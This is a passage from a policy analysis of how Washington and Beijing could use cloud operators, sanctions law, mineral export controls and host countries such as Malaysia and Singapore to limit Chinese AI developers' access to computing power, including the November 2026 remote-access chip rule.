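Amazon Web Services (AWS) says that Beijing Sinnet Technology operates and provides services from its Beijing region, and that Ningxia Western Cloud Data Technology (NWCD) does the same for its Ningxia region. Sinnet has run the Beijing region since 2016. In November 2017 it agreed to buy AWS's equipment there for up to 2 billion yuan, then about $300 million. AWS said that Chinese law barred foreign companies from owning or operating certain cloud technology. AWS kept the intellectual property, so Sinnet owns the equipment but not the cloud software.

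Azure began operating in China in March 2014 with two regions and added a fifth in March 2022, which Microsoft said doubled its capacity there. The legal operator is Shanghai Blue Cloud, a wholly owned subsidiary of Beijing 21Vianet. Microsoft's *Azure Go China Playbook*, a guide for customers, describes the Chinese service as physically separate from the global one and based on technology that Microsoft licenses to 21Vianet.

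| Part of the service | AWS | Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Sinnet in Beijing, NWCD in Ningxia | 21Vianet, through Shanghai Blue Cloud |
| Data centres | Run by the two operators | 21Vianet's |
| Servers | Sinnet bought those in Beijing; ownership in Ningxia is less clear | Ownership is unclear |
| Software | AWS owns it | Microsoft owns it and licenses it to 21Vianet |
| Customer contracts | With the Chinese operator | With 21Vianet |
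| Customer data | Stay in the region unless the customer moves them | With 21Vianet; Microsoft says it has no access |
| Accounts | Separate from global AWS accounts | Separate from global Azure accounts |

Both clouds let customers create encryption keys with a service that runs inside the Chinese regions, so the operator also controls the hardware that holds those keys. Customers can protect stored files by encrypting them before upload and keeping the key elsewhere, but training a model generally requires chips to work on decrypted data.

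A company that uses Azure in both Shanghai and Singapore needs two accounts under two contracts. Only a legal entity in mainland China can buy the Chinese service, and large customers normally commit for three years. The two clouds' networks are also separate, so a private line from the Chinese service to global Azure counts as a connection to an outside site.

In November 2026, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft office services ran poorly around the world for more than ten hours, but users in China barely noticed, according to CGTN's *Why China barely felt Microsoft’s outage* (2026). CGTN is a Chinese state broadcaster and presented the outage as a lesson in data sovereignty. The episode is some evidence that Microsoft's services in China run on separate systems, but the effect there may also have been small because many Chinese organisations no longer use Microsoft's products.

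### An order to stop serving one customer

Suppose a Chinese AI developer, X, rents machines from Azure in Shanghai and uses a global Azure account in Singapore to serve its foreign users. The US and Chinese governments both want X cut off.

Beijing would send its order to close the Shanghai account directly to 21Vianet. Finding X should be easy because 21Vianet already has to verify its customers' real names, and a company must show its state-registered business licence. 21Vianet signed the contract and runs the machines, so it can suspend X without asking Microsoft. Microsoft says 21Vianet may similarly suspend a website whose owner fails to register with the police within 30 days.

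In the summer of 2017, Sinnet, AWS's partner in China, told its customers to stop using or hosting unapproved software for getting round China's internet censorship. Its staff said it could shut down the services of customers who refused. Sinnet was acting on instructions from the authorities. AWS said that Sinnet was responsible for making sure customers in China obeyed local law.

The US government would have to start with Microsoft, which did not sign the contract, has no access to X's data, and might not know that X was a customer. Microsoft could ask 21Vianet to close the account, but 21Vianet is a Chinese company and would risk punishment under China's counter-sanctions law if it complied.

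Microsoft could still withdraw its own help. Customers with the most expensive support plans get a senior engineer from the "technology licensor", which is Microsoft. If the Treasury put blocking sanctions on X, that engineer could no longer advise X, but X would keep its machines.

An American company that sells directly to Chinese customers can do more. In 2020, after BIS put the Harbin Institute of Technology on the Entity List, MathWorks withdrew the university's licences for MATLAB, a program that engineers use for calculations and simulations. It could do this because it had issued the licences itself, whereas Microsoft offers Azure in China through 21Vianet.

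X's account in Singapore reverses the position:

| X's account | Order from Washington | Order from Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Azure in Shanghai | Microsoft can withdraw its support and ask 21Vianet to act | 21Vianet closes the account |
| Azure in Singapore | Microsoft closes the account | Beijing can forbid X to use it, or put pressure on Microsoft in China |

The US government is also unlikely to learn much about the Shanghai account. If Microsoft's description of its Chinese service is accurate, the company has no customer data there to hand over under the Cloud Act. Microsoft might be able to learn from billing totals how much computing 21Vianet sells, but not what X does with its share.

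### Cutting off the whole service

If 21Vianet refused to drop X, Washington could threaten everything that the American firm supplies to the operator.

Chips are the easiest thing to withhold, and the United States already withholds the most advanced ones. Sinnet, NWCD and 21Vianet are Chinese companies, so any supplier needs a licence to ship them these chips. The three companies can still buy most ordinary servers. AWS also designs some of its own server parts, including the circuit boards that handle each machine's networking and storage. Sinnet could not easily replace these with Chinese parts.

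Stopping software updates would take a further legal step, because most commercial software can go to an ordinary Chinese company without a licence. If BIS put Shanghai Blue Cloud on the Entity List, Microsoft would need permission to send it updates covered by US export law, and BIS would probably refuse. If the Affiliates Rule returns in January 2027, listing Beijing 21Vianet would have the same effect, because 21Vianet owns all of Shanghai Blue Cloud. Listing the parent company, VNET Group, whose shares trade in New York, might not have that effect, because the rule counts only ownership. VNET controls its licensed Chinese companies through contracts instead of shares, a common way to get around limits on foreign ownership.

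To stop support and consulting, the president would probably have to use emergency powers, as the US did against Russia in 2024. The president could also order Microsoft to cancel 21Vianet's right to use its software. If 21Vianet kept using the software, it would be infringing Microsoft's rights, but Microsoft would have to sue in a Chinese court. It would be hard to persuade that court to close a cloud used by Chinese businesses just because Washington wanted it closed.

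None of these steps by itself turns off a machine already running. The operator would first miss security fixes and new features, and later run short of parts. Sinnet has run the Beijing region for years with its own staff, so it could probably manage alone for some time, as AWS says its sovereign cloud in Germany could. A two-month training run might finish before the decline mattered.

It is not publicly known whether Microsoft or AWS could disable the Chinese service remotely, for instance through an update or by letting a security certificate expire. If either could, it could probably do so only once. Banks, factories and hospitals would lose their systems along with X, and the company's employees in China might face prosecution for sabotage. Customers in Europe would also learn that an American cloud firm was able and willing to do this to them.

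The American firm can also end the partnership in an orderly way. It would stop supplying new services, and the operator would help customers move. Regulators would probably expect something like the three months' notice in the ministry's draft, and Microsoft's customers may have contracts with years left to run. An orderly exit would therefore be far too slow to stop one developer's training run.

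Beijing can end the service much more simply by withdrawing the operator's licence. The 2016 draft would have barred telecoms companies from supplying network services to an unlicensed cloud. Data centres are of little use without a network connection, even if the machines still work.

### Why the operator would side with Beijing

In the earlier model of compliance, 21Vianet has much more to lose at home (H) than Washington can threaten (L). VNET's revenue in 2025 was 9.95 billion yuan ($1.42 billion), of which 7.43 billion came from data centres, according to Bamboo Works' *AI computing demand drives VNET revenue up 20% in 2025* (2026). The other 2.52 billion yuan includes its Microsoft cloud business, so losing Microsoft would cost VNET at most about a quarter of its revenue. But VNET needs Chinese telecoms licences for both its data centres and its cloud business, so Beijing can threaten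 nearly all of its revenue.

VNET has American investors, and a ban on buying its shares would hurt it. But the pressure would have to be very strong to outweigh the threat of losing its licences.

Sinnet also has other customers, including Huawei Cloud, for which it provides data centres. The summary of its 2024 annual report, *2024 年年度报告摘要* (光环新网 [Sinnet], 2025), mentions a supplier award from Huawei Cloud. In August 2023 Sinnet began renting out its own AI computing power, and by April 2025 it had more than 4,000 petaflops (quadrillion operations a second). If those are 16-bit operations, this equals about 4,000 H100s. AWS does not control this business, so Sinnet would still have computing power to offer AI customers after a break with AWS.

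Sinnet may become easier to pressure if it expands abroad. It and its controlling shareholder have been planning an AI and cloud data centre in Malaysia, for which Sinnet had Chinese approval by April 2025. As a Chinese company, Sinnet would need a US licence to put advanced chips there, and Washington could refuse it as a penalty for something Sinnet did in Beijing. This leverage would come from Sinnet's foreign operations and would not depend on AWS's brand on the Beijing region.

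### AI chips in the Chinese regions

The Chinese regions would matter more to a contest over compute if they held many powerful chips. AWS has offered machines there with Nvidia's V100, which dates from 2017, and T4, a smaller chip from 2018. A V100 does about 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 125 × 16 = 2,000. An H100 has nearly eight times as much, and INF Tech's rental of 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia equals about 41,400 V100s by this measure:

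82,800,000 ÷ 2,000 = 41,400

V100s are still good for running smaller models and for research. A developer with a choice would not train a leading model on them.

Reuters' *Microsoft retreats in China* reports that US export controls have held back Microsoft's AI and cloud businesses in China. The controls affect Chinese providers too, but Alibaba and Huawei can use chips they designed themselves in their data centres. Azure and AWS depend more on American chips, so the controls hurt them more.

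BIS could let the Chinese regions add AI capacity by licensing H200s for them under its January 2026 terms. If Sinnet bought some, Washington would have conditions on remote access to enforce in AWS's Beijing region, and Sinnet would have a reason to comply if it wanted more chips. But BIS could impose the same conditions on Alibaba, so the leverage would come from the chips, regardless of whose cloud software ran on them.

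### What the American firms earn

Public figures for AWS in China are inconsistent. AppInChina (2026), a company that sells market-entry services, lists AWS's revenue as $519 million and its share of the Chinese cloud market as 5.8 per cent, against 37 per cent for Alibaba, 17 for Huawei and 10 for Tencent. The revenue figures for the three Chinese firms imply a total market of $14.7 billion, which matches the research firm Omdia's figure for the last quarter of 2025, reported in IT-Online's *China raises cloud spending* (2026). AppInChina's revenues therefore seem to cover three months. But $519 million is 3.5 per cent of that market, while a 5.8 per cent share would be about $853 million. Multiplying these two amounts by four gives annual revenue of between $2.1 billion and $3.4 billion.

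Sinnet's accounts are more reliable but cover only part of AWS's business in China. Sinnet's cloud revenue was 5.10 billion yuan (about $0.7 billion) in 2024. Some of that came from an advertising-technology subsidiary, so AWS's Beijing region had less than 1.8 per cent of a Chinese market that Sinnet puts at $40 billion. If even AppInChina's low estimate is right, NWCD must sell roughly twice as much in Ningxia as Sinnet does in Beijing. That is possible, but outsiders cannot easily check because NWCD is not publicly traded.

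All these figures measure what customers pay, and the Chinese operators keep part of it. Even if AWS received the full $3.4 billion, that would be 2.6 per cent of its 2025 worldwide revenue of $129 billion.

Sinnet's cloud revenue fell by 8 per cent in 2024, while the Chinese market grew by 13 per cent. Some of the fall came from its advertising subsidiary, whose sales dropped by 27 per cent. Cloud revenue fell again in 2025, though spending across the Chinese market was by then growing at 26 per cent a year. 光环新网's *2025 年年度报告* (2026) attributes the 2025 fall to changes in customers' businesses and to Sinnet dropping some customers.

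Microsoft said in 2024 that China provided 1.5 per cent of its worldwide revenue across all its products. That is about $3.7 billion of its $245 billion in revenue for the year to June 2024. The United States provided about $125 billion, or 34 times as much. If Washington and Beijing gave Microsoft conflicting orders about X's Singapore account, its own interests would strongly favour obeying Washington.

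Azure's Chinese service looked more promising a few years ago. It had supplied more than 100,000 business customers by March 2018, according to *Microsoft, 21Vianet Extend China Cloud Partnership* (Yang, 2018). Microsoft said that it and 21Vianet had achieved "unprecedented, robust three-digit growth" over nearly four years, though high percentage growth is easier for a business that starts from nothing.

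### Retreat in 2025 and 2026

Google has no cloud region in mainland China that either government could use to enforce limits on computing power. It moved its search service out of the mainland in 2010 because of censorship and cyberattacks. It later worked on a version of its cloud for countries that want local control over data and considered offering it in China, but had dropped the project by 2020.

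Microsoft considered leaving China in 2023, according to Reuters, because some executives thought the political risk too great for the money it earned there. It stayed, but over five years it has closed at least 15 branch offices and joint ventures in the country. Since 2017 Beijing has encouraged public bodies to buy domestic software. Reuters reviewed six government procurement guides from December 2023 to May 2026. Five did not recommend any Microsoft product, and the sixth allowed a special edition of Windows, subject to extra management requirements.

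In June 2026 Microsoft told some Azure employees in Beijing and Shanghai that their jobs would end on 6 July, though some could move to Canada instead. Feng (2026), in *Microsoft cuts hundreds of mainland cloud jobs*, gives estimates of 200 to 400 job cuts and calls this at least the third round in two years. Employees linked the cuts to tighter data rules in the US and China. These employees worked for Microsoft, not 21Vianet, and their departure does not by itself mean that the Chinese service is closing.

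The two oldest Azure regions in China were also due to retire on 1 July 2026, according to a blog post, *Retirement* (2025). Customers had to move to other Chinese regions, and the recommended one was the newer China North 3. Cloud firms normally replace old data centres, and moving customers within China suggests that 21Vianet and Microsoft meant to keep serving them.

AWS has scaled back in China with less publicity. It closed an AI research laboratory in Shanghai in 2025, but both of its Chinese regions still accept customers. As of August 2026, Microsoft had no plans to leave China either.

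### Would Washington gain anything by using it?

If US cloud firms withdrew completely from China, they would do little damage to Chinese AI. Their regions there have few advanced chips, and customers that need ordinary servers can move to Alibaba, Huawei or Tencent. Moving would be inconvenient, because software written for AWS often needs changes to run on another cloud. The withdrawal would not stop a serious AI developer, which probably trains its models somewhere else already.

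Foreign companies would find it harder than Chinese companies to replace AWS or Azure in China. Many use these services because their systems elsewhere run on the same software, and Sinnet lists Chinese subsidiaries of multinationals among its main customers. If the US clouds withdrew, an American carmaker's factory in Shanghai could suffer more than ByteDance would.

If Washington shut down the cloud in Shanghai to punish one developer, it would also risk losing a more useful source of leverage, its power over the Azure accounts that Chinese companies use abroad. By the mid-2020s, serving these companies was Microsoft's largest China-linked business. ByteDance and Shein use global Azure to handle data under foreign laws, and some Chinese companies use it to reach OpenAI's models, which OpenAI does not offer in China. Microsoft holds these accounts directly, so Washington can order it to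 close them. A shutdown in Shanghai would give other Chinese companies good reason to move their foreign business off Azure before they were targeted too.

The earlier argument for using leverage before it shrinks is weak here, because little leverage remains and waiting preserves the accounts abroad.

The local-partner clouds could be more useful if both governments accepted a limit on training runs. Beijing could order Sinnet, NWCD and 21Vianet to refuse oversized jobs, which they could spot from their billing records. AWS and Microsoft use much the same software in China as elsewhere, so the two governments could test a common method of measuring training runs on these clouds. Chinese data law might stop the operators from sending the results abroad, and Washington would still have to trust the reports or negotiate a right to check them. Even a perfect system would cover only a small part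 of China's computing power, because the largest training runs would take place in Chinese firms' own data centres.

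## Retaliation by Beijing and the choices of host countries

21Vianet, the Chinese company that runs Azure in Shanghai, would side with Beijing because Beijing issues its licences. Foreign firms face a harder choice, because since 2020 China has built up laws that can punish them for obeying American restrictions. If a Malaysian data-centre owner evicts a Chinese tenant to satisfy the US government, for example, the tenant may have a claim against it under Chinese law. China can also withhold minerals that American industry needs. The countries where the data centres stand also have choices, because they control the sites, the customs posts and the police.

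### China's legal tools

Under the Unreliable Entity List, created in September 2020, China's commerce ministry can punish a foreign company for cutting off a Chinese company against normal market practice, or for harming China's security or interests. It can bar the company from trading with China or investing there, fine it, and keep its staff out of the country. In February 2025 the ministry listed PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, after accusing it of boycotting cotton from Xinjiang. American law presumes that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour and bans their import, so PVH could not use the cotton in clothes for its home market. A cloud firm that drops a Chinese customer on the US government's orders would face much the same conflict between American law and Chinese rules.

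The blocking rules of January 2021 deal with foreign laws that stop Chinese companies from doing business with companies in third countries. They work in stages:

1. A Chinese company that runs into such a law reports it to the commerce ministry within 30 days.
2. A government panel led by the ministry decides whether the foreign law is unjustified.
3. If it is, the ministry can issue an order that forbids compliance with it. Companies may apply for an exemption.
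4. A Chinese company that loses business because someone obeyed the foreign law anyway can sue for damages in a Chinese court.

The November 2026 rule on remote access closely fits this description because it restricts what a developer in Shanghai can rent from an operator in Johor. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry's complaint that Washington had interfered in "the normal trade and cooperation between Chinese enterprises and those of other countries". This wording is close to that of the blocking rules, though the ministry did not invoke them.

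The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 goes further than the blocking rules. If someone helps to design or carry out "discriminatory restrictive measures" against China, the government can freeze their property in China, refuse them visas and forbid people in China to deal with them, and they cannot appeal. Another clause forbids any organisation or individual to carry out such measures and lets the victims sue. This clause applies without an order from the ministry, which the blocking rules require. A Chinese offshore engineering company has already brought a claim of this kind in the Nanjing Maritime Court against a foreign customer that had stopped paying because of foreign sanctions, and the customer settled.

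China can also retaliate with export controls on minerals. A December 2024 notice, reprinted by Guangxi News, forbids exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to the American military. Under the same notice, China will in principle refuse licences to export gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials such as synthetic diamond to the United States. Anyone in any country who passes Chinese goods on to an American buyer in breach of these rules is also liable. The minerals clause has been suspended since November 2025. When it is in force, a Korean trader who resells Chinese gallium to a chip factory in Texas breaks Chinese law, much as a trader who resells Nvidia's best chips to Shenzhen without a licence breaks American law.

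Beijing can use the first three tools to punish a firm for obeying Washington. Mineral controls mostly hurt companies that had nothing to do with the dispute, and they work only if those companies and their customers persuade the US government to change its policy.

### The double bind

Suppose the US Treasury orders Microsoft to close the Singapore account of a Chinese AI developer. If Microsoft keeps the account open, it commits an offence in the United States, where a conflicting Chinese law is generally no excuse. If it closes the account, the developer can sue it in China, and the ministry can list it or act against its remaining staff and sales there. Microsoft would almost certainly close the account and accept the punishment in China, because it earns about 34 times as much in the United States.

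A Malaysian operator's position is less predictable. It may own nothing in China that a court could seize, but it may buy its batteries and transformers there. In the earlier model of compliance, a penalty from Beijing works like a home penalty (H). With that model's numbers, the operator would keep its tenant if dropping it would mean losing more than $50 million in China.

Beijing can also obstruct an American rule without punishing anyone. Chip suppliers must now find out who owns a data centre's tenants and be able to give that information to BIS. China's Data Security Law bars organisations in China from giving foreign law-enforcement bodies data stored in China unless officials approve. If Beijing applied this ban to ownership records, a Chinese tenant could not complete the supplier's checks. But the supplier would then have to treat the missing information as a warning sign and withhold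 the chips, so the tenant would lose the computing power even though its ownership stayed secret.

In practice China uses these laws selectively. TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020, and the Dutch company ASML withholds its best chipmaking machines, yet Beijing has put neither on the Unreliable Entity List because it needs what they still sell. It has preferred to list American arms makers, which sell little in China, and companies whose products it can replace. In March 2025 it barred Illumina, an American maker of gene sequencers with Chinese competitors, from selling its machines in China. The operator of a data centre full of Nvidia chips is in a position more like TSMC's than Illumina's, because Chinese developers want to rent from it again. Firms can also avoid a confrontation by letting a contract expire and giving commercial reasons, which makes a lawsuit against them much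 harder to win.

### The exchange of autumn 2025

The main test of whether Beijing would retaliate came at the end of September 2025, when BIS extended its blacklist to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies. On 9 October China announced six sets of controls. According to 聯合新聞網's *川習APEC峰會鋪路 中國延長暫停稀土等出口管制2個月*, a Taiwanese news report, they covered five more rare earths, the equipment and technology for processing rare earths, synthetic diamond, and lithium batteries and their materials. Chinese citizens could no longer help foreign rare-earth projects without permission.

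The most ambitious part copied American methods. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to ship certain goods from one foreign country to another if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of the goods' value. China would normally have refused licences for buyers on its blacklists and for subsidiaries in which those buyers held 50 per cent or more, the same threshold BIS had just adopted.

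President Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. He and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and within two weeks both governments had suspended their new rules for a year. China also suspended the gallium and germanium ban.

The timing and the year that followed, in which BIS added almost nobody to the Entity List, suggest that China's rare earth controls led Washington to give up the Affiliates Rule. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions as long as China kept supplying the minerals. But Tan notes that heavy American tariffs had also provoked the Chinese controls, and the Busan deal covered tariffs, port fees and farm goods too. Nobody outside the talks can say how much the Affiliates Rule mattered. Washington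 also conceded little by giving up a broad rule that it could restore at any time.

China's controls also hurt China, because each supply scare makes a rival supply chain easier to finance. After China restricted seven other rare earths in April 2025, the Pentagon took a stake in MP Materials, the main American producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price.

A dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker, showed in the same weeks the risk to countries caught between the United States and China. Nexperia's Chinese parent, Wingtech, was already on the Entity List, and the Affiliates Rule had just extended the listing to Nexperia. On 30 September the Dutch government took control of major decisions at the company. It said it wanted to protect European technology, but court papers showed that American officials had told the government in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive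 to escape the rule. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Guangdong, which packages most of the company's chips. Carmakers on three continents ran short, and the disruption reached car factories in neighbouring countries within days of the Dutch action. China let shipments resume in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order.

### Beijing's response to the November 2026 measures

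BIS released the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, two days before Mr Trump landed in Shenzhen for a summit of Pacific economies. China had a lot to lose from the rule. According to The Business Times, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggling.

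China's foreign ministry replied the next day, promising "necessary measures", and The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures "if the US persists". Neither ministry named a measure or a deadline.

Mr Xi greeted Mr Trump at the airport for the summit. The chip rule took effect on 19 November, the day of their talks, but the official Chinese account of the talks did not mention it. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes Mr Xi as saying that the two sides should manage disputes they cannot yet settle and prevent escalation.

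Analysts give several reasons for this restraint. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that Beijing sees Mr Trump as a check on harder-line officials. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in a syndicated report carried by NDTV that renewed rare-earth controls would end the truce and that China's priority is to stop further export controls. Mr Trump had also suggested that week that China might be allowed to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years. These explanations come from outside the Chinese government, but they are consistent with what China did next.

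China could have restored the gallium and germanium ban by letting its suspension expire, but it extended the suspension instead. Press reports have given different end dates, but the commerce ministry's notice confirms that the extension runs from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027. Earlier reports gave 27 November 2026, which was the end of the first suspension. 聯合新聞網 reports that the first suspension began on 9 November 2025. The rest of the truce ends on 10 January.

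| Measure | Position |
|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended through 10 January 2027 |
| China's controls of October 2025 on rare earths, batteries and technology | Suspended through 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Suspended through 27 January 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to the US military | In force |
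| China's licences for seven rare earths, from April 2025 | In force |

The last two rows matter more than the truce suggests. World Journal points out that the suspension never covered dysprosium and terbium, which are needed for the high-performance magnets in weapons. China still licenses them case by case, so it can retaliate by slowing deliveries without announcing anything, and this would be hard to distinguish from ordinary paperwork delays. US officials were already complaining in November that magnets were arriving too slowly.

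China's share of world production also varies by mineral. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* gives US government estimates that China produces 99 per cent of the world's low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, but only 36 per cent of its mined antimony.

The two-month extension lets Beijing use the threat again in the next round. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners over excess factory capacity, including a 20 per cent rate for China. A Chinese spokesman responded the next day that China "reserves the right to take necessary measures", according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November,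 and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to press for stricter chip controls once the new Congress sits in January.

Beijing has another reason to wait. Foreign data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get licences for their existing Chinese tenants. If BIS grants many of them, China will have lost little. If BIS refuses nearly all, China can respond after both of its suspensions expire.

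### What the host countries can do

The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. None of the five has to enforce it, but each has its own powers over chips and data centres.

| Country | Powers it can use | Examples of what is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Customs law; prosecution for false declarations and fraud | Its standing as a trading and finance centre |
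| Malaysia | Permits for chips that leave the country; investment approvals; disclosure rules in preparation | About $30 billion of data-centre and cloud investment approved in nine months |
| Indonesia | Customs checks; import and business permits | Rentals such as INF Tech's; $1.7 billion promised by Microsoft |
| Thailand | A 2019 law on goods useful for weapons of mass destruction; conditions on tax breaks | A $3.8 billion TikTok data-hosting project, approved in 2025 |
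| Brazil | Import licences; a 2025 law that allows retaliation against foreign trade measures | A TikTok data centre in Ceará, announced at more than 200 billion reais (about $37 billion) |

A host could use these powers to learn a great deal about chips. Import declarations would show how many arrived, export permits would show how many left, and an inspector could count the rest. These checks would catch smuggling but not unlawful rentals, because rented chips stay where they are and only the operator's customer records show who uses them. To police rentals, a government would have to require operators to disclose their customers. Teoh (2026) notes in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that Malaysia has no such rule. Malaysia also does not require a licence to import AI chips.

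Nvidia fills part of the gap by contract. According to Teoh, it requires its cloud partners to share some customer information and to keep Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services. That cap keeps a data centre below the 50 per cent share at which BIS says that chips were "for" a Chinese company. It does not keep a large data centre within the new limit of about 758 H100s for all Chinese customers together:

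758 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 1,547

Any data centre with more than about 1,550 H100s can therefore respect Nvidia's cap and still need a licence.

### Singapore and Megaspeed

*Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, states that the country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but expects companies to take them into account and will not condone the use of fraud to get round them. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud by false representation in a related server case. The offence in such a case is lying to the supplier about where the servers will go, so a company that tells its supplier the truth and breaks only American law has committed no crime in Singapore.

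Singapore's police and customs, acting on their own initiative, began investigating Megaspeed, the cloud company that BIS blacklisted in November 2026, in the same month over possible false declarations about server purchases. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that Singapore first learned of American interest in the company on 24 June 2025, when BIS officers came to check on shipments. Police interviewed Ms Huang, Megaspeed's former head, that day and took her passport. In February 2026 they concluded they had too little evidence to charge her over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company and barred her from returning. The inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

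Much of the difficulty arises because the evidence is spread across three countries. The companies under investigation sent servers through Singapore to Malaysia without selling them in Singapore. ABC Color's *Singapur afirma que sigue investigando si Megaspeed desvió chips de EE.UU* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Lawrence Wong as saying that some of the chips never physically entered Singapore. Singapore had the contracts, Malaysia had the machines, and the United States had intelligence about the suspected users. Mr Wong said that Singapore had asked Washington for information and that "not all of it was forthcoming".

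ABC Color also cites American press reports that Megaspeed bought more than $800 million of chips for Malaysia between July 2025 and February 2026. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. If both reports are right, other sellers supplied the company for eight months after Nvidia stopped, while two governments were investigating.

Singapore is now working on a mechanism under which, in Mr Wong's words, "America can do its own enforcement". The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* gives few details of it beyond information sharing. The mechanism suits a small state because American officials get their checks and Singapore does not have to tell Beijing that it enforces American law.

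### Malaysia's change of course

Malaysia did more in two weeks than Singapore did in two years. On 10 November its trade minister, Johari Ghani, said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal request from abroad. Three days later his ministry said that nobody had cleared the company and that it was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country. On 24 November, after the United States had blacklisted seven firms, the ministry had the national investment agency tell data centres not to host, lease space to or serve them.

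Malaysia has required permits for American AI chips leaving the country since July 2025. Mr Johari now plans to require data centres by law to disclose their electricity use and how many AI chips they import. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* reports that data centres will have to declare only chips under American export controls, so an operator with Chinese chips would not have to declare them. The ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China. Many operators have promised their clients confidentiality, and a landlord that supplies only space and power may not know who uses the machines. A separate data-centre bill is not due in parliament until 2027, and the American deadline for existing tenants is in February.

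Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg on 25 November that "we will comply" with the rules. Investment figures in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) suggest why. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Across all industries, the United States was the largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit ($14.6 billion), compared with about 38 billion ringgit ($9.2 billion) from China. But people in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

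Lenders reacted before the rule appeared. Bankers told Teoh that about half the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled. YTL Power, whose data-centre arm is an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market value that week as investors tried to assess its exposure to Megaspeed. A former manager of a Malaysian project, now in Shanghai, told Mustaffa that up to half the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". In Singapore, banks were reconsidering a plan by Aolani Cloud to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

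The damage to the Malaysian economy as a whole looks bearable. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* cites a worst case from CIMB, a Malaysian bank, in which data centres are disrupted for six months and developers postpone a quarter of current construction. This would lower growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points; the government expected growth of about 5 per cent in 2026. Data centres employ few people once they are running, and much of the money spent on them goes abroad to pay for chips. The losses would fall mainly on Johor's landowners, builders and lenders.

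### Threats against countries that tolerate evasion

BIS has said it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. Legal 500 mentions two possible penalties besides import restrictions, new licence requirements and Entity List entries. BIS could downgrade a country's export-control status, which would make many other American goods harder to buy, or temporarily forbid exports to the people involved.

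Import restrictions are the least convincing threat, although they sound the most frightening. The Supreme Court has ruled out tariffs under the president's emergency powers. An older trade law lets him restrict imports from a person or company that violates national-security export controls, but that applies to the smuggler, not the country. He could also restrict a type of product on security grounds after a BIS investigation. For Malaysia, the obvious product is semiconductors, since the country packages and tests about 13 per cent of the world's chips. But some of the factories belong to American companies such as Intel, so a restriction severe enough to worry the Malaysian government would hurt those companies too.

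Brazil's experience suggests that a large country may refuse American demands. In July 2025 Mr Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on many Brazilian goods, partly over the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. A Brazilian court convicted Mr Bolsonaro in September anyway, and the United States later dropped the extra tariff on coffee and beef, which had raised prices for American shoppers. Ending a few data-centre leases would be a much smaller concession than halting a trial, but a Brazilian government that gave way to an open threat would still lose political support at home.

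On the evidence so far, blacklisting individual companies works better. Within about a day of the American listing, Malaysia told its data centres to shun seven firms, and it did not need to change any law. Banks need even less prompting. One banker told Teoh that "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you".

The threat could also backfire because it may punish governments unfairly. A government can hardly stop evasion it does not know about, and Singapore says it did not get all the information it asked for. It is also unclear what counts as tolerating evasion. Singapore prosecutes false declarations but declines to enforce American law, which a hostile official in Washington could call tolerance. If a cooperative government is punished anyway, others will see less reason to cooperate.

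Beijing can also threaten host countries. In April 2025 its commerce ministry warned that it would retaliate against any country that made a trade deal with Washington at China's expense. China is the largest trading partner of most Southeast Asian countries. Malaysia can explain the eviction of seven blacklisted firms as a response to suspected smuggling, but a general ban on Chinese tenants would be much harder to explain to Beijing. That may be why Malaysian ministers talk about permits and disclosure and leave the decision on tenants to BIS.

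### Would hosts turn to Chinese chips?

Tan worries that costly customer checks will push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips. This concern is most serious in Southeast Asia, where he expects the co-location market to grow 42 per cent faster than in the rest of the world over the next five to seven years. If the region buys Chinese chips, it might also adopt Chinese technical standards.

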